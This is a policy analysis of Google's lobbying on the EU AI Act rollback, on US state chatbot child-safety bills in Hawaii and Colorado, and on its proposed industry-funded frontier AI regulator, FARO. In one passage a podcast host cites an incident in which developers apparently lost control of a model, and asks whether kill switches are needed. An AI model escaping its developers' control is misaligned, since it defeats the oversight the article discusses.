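| Allow sensitive personal data for correcting bias in all AI systems and models | Included, with conditions |

The first request fits poorly with Walker's speech, because computing power is an input. In 2023, Google had opposed computing-power thresholds and pointed out that they could miss capable models trained with less computing power. Two years later, it asked for a higher threshold, together with a way to catch those models.

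Google sent its requests to a public consultation, and the paper is also in the German parliament's lobby register. The Omnibus is good evidence that Google and Walker wanted lighter rules, but they said so openly.

### The watchdogs' analysis and Google's silence

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which compares eight of the Commission's proposed changes with the industry's requests. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, counts seven of the eight as close to industry positions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the remaining one, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers. Five of the changes concern privacy law and three concern the AI Act. Of the AI Act changes, the two groups quote Google only on the use of sensitive data to correct bias. On the delay and on registration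 they quote trade associations, some of which have Google as a member, and on the delay they also quote Meta. They could have added Google's own request to defer the deadline.

The Commission's proposal, which the groups criticised, would have ended registration for systems that are used in high-risk areas but that companies had judged not to be high-risk. The adopted regulation keeps these systems in the public database but requires less information about them. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for an end to all mandatory registration.

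The groups also allege that technology companies courted the far right in the European Parliament. Their figures are for Meta, which had met far-right members 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. Against Google they cite one dinner, which six French members of the Rassemblement National hosted in Strasbourg a few days after the Commission presented the Omnibus. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reported more broadly that companies such as Google had increased their meetings with far-right groups. A single dinner cannot establish an increase, and the groups do not say what the guests discussed.

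The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' replies to such accusations, invited Google to respond. Google did not reply, and neither did Meta or Microsoft. The public therefore lacks Google's account of the dinner and of its part in the proposals, although the company's failure to reply is not an admission.

### What a matching text can prove

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Google asked the EU to extend this permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models". A month later the Commission proposed an extension. Article 4a of the final regulation closely matches Google's request in substance, and extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

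Google wanted the change and asked for it before the Commission published its proposal, but this does not prove that the Commission acted because Google asked. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, made almost the same request, and there was an independent argument for the change. The maker of a hiring tool may be unable to remove a bias that comes from Google's model, and Google, as the model's developer, did not have the same permission as the toolmaker to use sensitive data to find that bias.

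The Commission proposed to allow the use of sensitive data where "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that the standard remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported. The final law uses that wording. It also requires companies to show that other data would not do, to keep the sensitive data from third parties and to delete it afterwards. Judged by the same method of matching text alone, the privacy regulators had as much influence on Article 4a as Google did, a conclusion the critics would not want to draw. Showing that Google caused the change would require evidence such as an internal Commission note that credits its request, or an unusual phrase that appeared first in Google's paper and then in the law.

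In a lobby paper early in 2025, Google asked the drafters of the Code to make checks for large-scale discrimination optional. In another that October, it asked for permission to use sensitive data to counter discrimination, arguing that this would make AI fairer. The two requests are compatible if Google wanted the freedom to look for bias without a duty to do so. Article 4a gives it that freedom by extending the permission to general-purpose models, and states that there is no obligation to use the permission.

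## US state chatbot laws and Google's plan for a federal regulator in 2026

In the United States, critics accuse Google of supporting chatbot laws so that it can shape them, whereas in Europe they accused it of weakening laws it would have preferred not to have. The US laws deal especially with what chatbots may say to children.

### Six bills and a law from Oregon

Oregon passed a chatbot law, SB 1546, in March 2026. Later that month, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared it with bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six were structured much like Oregon's law. Typically, a chatbot would have to remind people regularly that it was not human. The company would have to prevent answers that prompt suicidal thoughts, and report to the state when it referred users to mental health services. Children would get extra protection, such as a ban on sexual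 content. But the six bills differed from Oregon's law in three ways.

Five of them, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots inside another service. A company that offered a chatbot as a separate app would have to comply, but it might escape the rules by putting the same chatbot into a search engine or a social network. Transformer named Google and Meta as companies that could benefit.

The bills also limited lawsuits. Under the strictest limits, only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. Without a private right of action, parents could not sue under it if a chatbot had sexual conversations with their child. Business groups have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha, cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws alone.

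Third, the bills set different tests for whether a company knew that a user was a child. Arizona's extra duties applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not protect a child who used a chatbot without an account. In Hawaii, the company needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", so a strong suspicion might not be enough. Jaisimha called such provisions a "technical loophole".

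Some critics oppose a weak law even when the alternative is no law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that a weak law would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. A campaigner who testified against the Colorado bill made the same point from experience. According to slowtechrevolution, in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, lawmakers who promise to strengthen a weak law later tend to say the next year that they have only just dealt with the subject.

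Transformer said the similar wording suggested some form of coordination. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but neither it nor the bills' sponsors answered questions about the carve-outs or Google's part in the drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said that technology lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments" and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

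Bagchi had no reason to embarrass Google, so his remark is better evidence than Connolly's that the company influenced the wording. It does not show that Google wrote whole bills. State legislators often borrow from one another, so a clause that Google suggested in one state could have spread to others without the company's help.

### What Google asked for in Hawaii

In its testimony on Hawaii's SB 3001, Google answered part of the question it would not answer for Transformer. Nahelani Parsons spoke for Google's government affairs team before two Senate committees on 10 February 2026. The legislature published her statement in the same file as *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

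Parsons called the bill "thoughtful and effective" and said that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. She then listed eight amendments, including these:

- Chatbots would remind children every three hours, instead of every hour, that they were talking to AI. Google said this would match the laws of California and New York.
- The bill would no longer cover people who used a chatbot as guests, because Google said it could meet the requirements only for users who were logged in.
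- The bill would no longer cover AI built into other products.
- Lawmakers would delete a subsection that, in Google's view, amounted to a private right of action.

The last three requests closely match the differences that Transformer found. By mid-March, Transformer counted Hawaii among the states with a carve-out for built-in chatbots. The order of events suggests that lawmakers gave Google at least some of what it wanted, although others may have asked for the same thing.

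The testimony is also evidence against the claim that Google wrote the Hawaii bill, because a company that had drafted the bill would be unlikely to request eight amendments, including one to exclude its own products. Google made these requests publicly and under its own name, whereas its request to the drafters of the EU Code of Practice was confidential. Parsons worked for the part of Google that Walker oversees, but her statement does not mention him.

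Google had a sensible reason to exclude some built-in AI. It cited Google Maps, which uses AI to suggest places, and Google Docs, where Gemini can summarise a long document. Few people who ask for a summary need to be told that Gemini is not human. However, Google proposed to delete the words that covered any built-in system, including a chatbot inside a social network, where a teenager could have the same conversation as in a separate app. The amendment went much further than Google's examples, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a minimum standard for the whole industry.

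In testimony, Google asked to delete the subsection on enforcement, while the state's consumer protection office asked to strengthen it so that the office could sue companies alongside the attorney general. The office also asked for money to hire a technologist who could explain to its lawyers how AI systems work.

Hawaii's attorney general, as well as industry, proposed narrowing the bill. The attorney general recommended deleting its restrictions on statements that simulate emotional dependence or romance, because the terms were vague and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. At the same hearing, Google praised the bill for restricting romantic personas. If legislators had removed that restriction, a critic who compared only the versions of the bill might have wrongly blamed Google.

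Other companies took a harder line than Google. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds applications on other companies' models, opposed the bill because it put the duties on businesses like Aidgentic and spared the model developers. Small companies in Europe had much the same complaint. The trade group NetChoice also opposed the bill, although Bos (2026), in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, called several of its main ideas "thoughtful policy concepts". In April another trade group, CCIA (2026), still warned that the bill's definition could cover customer service chats and productivity software, so any carve-out the bill had by then did not satisfy the whole industry.

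Hawaii's bill got as far as a conference draft, the stage where the two chambers try to agree on a text. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They include four of the six states Transformer named: Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska.

### Is Gemini covered in Colorado?

Colorado's HB 26-1263 is a good test of the charge because lawmakers removed the most disputed carve-out and then restored part of it. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May 2026, and its main requirements apply to companies from January 2027.

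In March, Colorado's chatbot bill still exempted chatbots inside other services, but the House removed that exemption. The 20 April version, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), has eleven exclusions, such as those for customer service tools and video game characters, but no general one for built-in chatbots. On 5 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added a narrower exemption for a feature within another program, with conditions about emotional companionship, conversational AI and social media. The Senate amended the bill again three days later, so the signed wording may differ.

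The Gemini app falls under the law on any reasonable reading. The public can use it, it mainly simulates human conversation, Google develops and offers it, and none of the exclusions applies.

It is harder to tell whether the law would cover Gemini inside Google Search. A short AI summary above the search results probably does not "primarily" simulate conversation, so the law would not cover it. But a 14-year-old might ask a question in Search and then keep talking to the AI there, as she might in the Gemini app. That case is unclear because the Senate committee exempted a feature within another program "that is not" a companion, a conversational AI service or a feature of a social media platform, and those words could describe either the feature or the program around it.

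If they describe the program, Google can say that Search is an ordinary search engine and that the chat inside it is therefore exempt. If they describe the feature, the chat is exempt only if it is not itself a conversational AI service. That reading makes the clause circular, because the clause is supposed to help define such a service, but the law would then probably cover the 14-year-old's conversation. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, but the first fits the grammar better, and a company's lawyers would have a respectable case for it.

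Colorado's separate clause on search engines protects a search engine that merely gives access to a chatbot, for example by linking to ChatGPT. It would not settle the question for Google, which would be offering its own chatbot.

The table applies the committee's text to Google's products.

| Product | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Yes |
| Chat with Gemini inside Search | Unclear |
| Gemini summaries in Docs, suggestions in Maps | Probably not |
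| Voice assistant on a phone or smart speaker | Not if it cannot produce sexual content or encourage talk of suicide |
| Gemini designed and marketed mainly for business use | No |

The new exemption does not cover chatbots inside social networks, so the Senate's version is more useful to Google than to Meta, though both stood to gain from the carve-out that Transformer described in March.

On other points, Colorado went against what Google had wanted in Hawaii. According to the summary of the signed act, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), companies must estimate the ages of both account holders and other users, so guests are covered again. The House also raised the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful answer as a separate violation.

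Enforcement is weaker than those penalties suggest. The House text made the attorney general responsible for it, but the final cost estimate, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), includes no new money or staff. Under that estimate, the attorney general's department would collect and publish the companies' annual reports within its existing budget. Jaisimha's worry about attorneys general seems justified here.

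The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) said in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* that students and community organisations had campaigned for the law. Two lawyers, Fox and Shah (2026), pointed to its exemptions in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*. The campaigner slowtechrevolution said that technology lobbyists had written the bill and described senators joking with Google lobbyists after a hearing, but produced no draft or email showing who wrote which parts.

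The campaigner objected more strongly to phrases such as "technically feasible" and "reasonable measures". When a senator asked who would set the standard, a lobbyist replied that the industry would, and that no standard existed yet. A court could still find a company's measures unreasonable, but it would have little to compare them with. The campaigner also feared that such laws would lead courts to throw out bereaved families' lawsuits. The House text has no clause to that effect, though a company could cite its compliance as evidence that it had been careful.

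### Privacy and age checks

The industry's main argument against stricter age rules is that a company cannot identify children without learning more about everyone. Bagchi told Transformer that Hawaii's bill could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about people's behavior. CCIA also warned that age checks under another Hawaii bill, on social media, might require sensitive personal information.

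A user's age is hard to determine, especially if the user has no account. A company may be unable to tell whether a guest asking for help with algebra is 14 or 40. It could ask for an identity document, which many adults would resent, or estimate the person's age by analyzing the conversation. Colorado chose estimation and left the method largely to companies.

But the privacy argument applies only to rules that treat children differently. Colorado requires companies to remind all users that they are talking to a machine and to direct all suicidal users to a crisis line, and companies can do both without knowing anyone's age. Privacy also doesn't explain why a chatbot inside another product should be exempt.

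### A regulator paid for by the industry

Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, proposes creating a federal regulator for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and relying mostly on existing law for everything else.

Google compares this regulator, FARO, to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. AI companies would fund FARO, which could then pay enough to hire experts. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not say in what proportions. A federal department, perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise it.

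Suppose Google had a new version of Gemini ready. In FARO's early years, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Google would publish its own safety framework, which would define levels of risk and the safeguards for each.
2. Before the release, it would tell FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. It would also give the government early access if the model advanced the state of the art in a sensitive field.
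3. Once a year, an outside auditor under contract to Google would check a predefined set of documents to see whether the company had kept to its framework.
4. Google could respond to any problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to FARO in confidence.

Later, once FARO had technical standards, auditors might examine the models themselves.

In 2023, Google opposed compulsory outside testing in Europe. By 2026, it accepted that companies might eventually have to submit their models to independent auditors. It also accepted a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide who must join FARO, but only until someone devised a test based on what models can do. In the early years, though, the auditor would mostly check whether Google had kept the promises in its own framework, so a company whose framework was too lenient could still pass.

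For widely used AI, such as chatbots, Google argued that anything illegal without AI is already illegal with it. It made an exception for children, saying federal law should require disclaimers, ban game-like rewards and make chatbots direct users to help when they mention self-harm. Google supported similar rules in Hawaii. The white paper leaves open who would enforce the federal rules and whether they would apply to chatbots inside other products, the two points disputed in the states.

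### Walker's defence of the plan

Walker defended the proposal in a 28 July interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He described it as a middle path between heavy regulation and none. He also called it "light-touch regulation that's still pro-innovation", which would support a critic's claim that he wants light regulation.

The host, Kevin Frazier, had once been a legal assistant at Google, but he challenged Walker. He cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which he said developers had lost control of a model. He asked whether such events called for something more drastic, such as a kill switch. Walker replied that FARO would complement classified government testing. When Frazier asked again at the end, Walker said the goal was to build safe models and never reach the "break glass" moment. He did not say whether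 the government should be able to switch a model off if that failed.

Frazier also asked whether FARO might be a "regulatory moat", a set of rules that protects large companies from competitors. Walker agreed that the board's make-up and incentives mattered, and said policymakers should learn from existing bodies. He proposed no limit on the industry's seats, and returned to the need for experts who could keep standards up to date. That need is a good reason to have engineers advise FARO, but a weaker reason to put their employers on its board.

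Walker also repeated that regulators should look at outputs, not inputs, but FARO's first audits would examine a company's procedures. He could reasonably answer that checking procedures is different from telling scientists how to build a model, though the plan still does not fit the principle neatly.

### Gondwe's criticism

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, published the most developed critique in August. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) first objects to the industry's role in FARO, because the companies would fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. It also criticizes Google's wish for the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator has to be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and Gondwe fears that companies would portray any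 delay as helping foreign competitors.

He objects more broadly to the distinction Google draws between frontier AI and everyday AI. Google wants a new institution to handle cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would leave harms from ordinary systems to existing laws, which usually require a specific act, an injured person and someone to blame. He gives the example of a local newsroom whose reporting is summarised by search engines and chatbots. Fewer people visit its website and its advertising income falls, yet nobody has clearly copied an article. Google's principle that illegal acts remain illegal does not help the newsroom, because there may have been no illegal act.

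Gondwe is right about that gap, and Google has an interest in it because it runs both a search engine and a chatbot. But his examples range from newsrooms to shift schedules to electricity prices, and one new regulator probably could not deal with all of them. Stronger labour, copyright or competition law might work better. Google's plan would allow such laws but would do little to bring them about.

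He also questions Google's hope that other countries would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. This could save poorer countries the cost of testing, but might leave them with an American standard that didn't cover their concerns, such as models that work badly in local languages. The same arrangement in Europe could let Google replace some European checks with FARO's.

Gondwe does not want lawmakers to reject the plan because it comes from Google. He says the company has real expertise and that several of its recommendations address real weaknesses. He proposes four safeguards for FARO:

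- People who represent the public interest should hold a majority on the board.
- The law should require companies to pay, and someone independent should manage the money.
- FARO should publish summaries of audit findings, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets.
- Rules should limit how easily officials move between FARO and the companies it oversees.

All four are compatible with the basic design, so Google could accept them without giving up the idea of an industry-funded regulator.

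### Who could block a model

Gondwe's safeguards would leave open whether anyone could stop a dangerous release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in controlling releases, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

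In its white paper, Google mentions verifying companies' safety practices before release and binding rules under a federal agency's "ultimate veto". But it does not explicitly give either FARO or the agency the power to block a particular model. In the early years, a company could apparently release a model once it had told FARO that it had followed its own framework.
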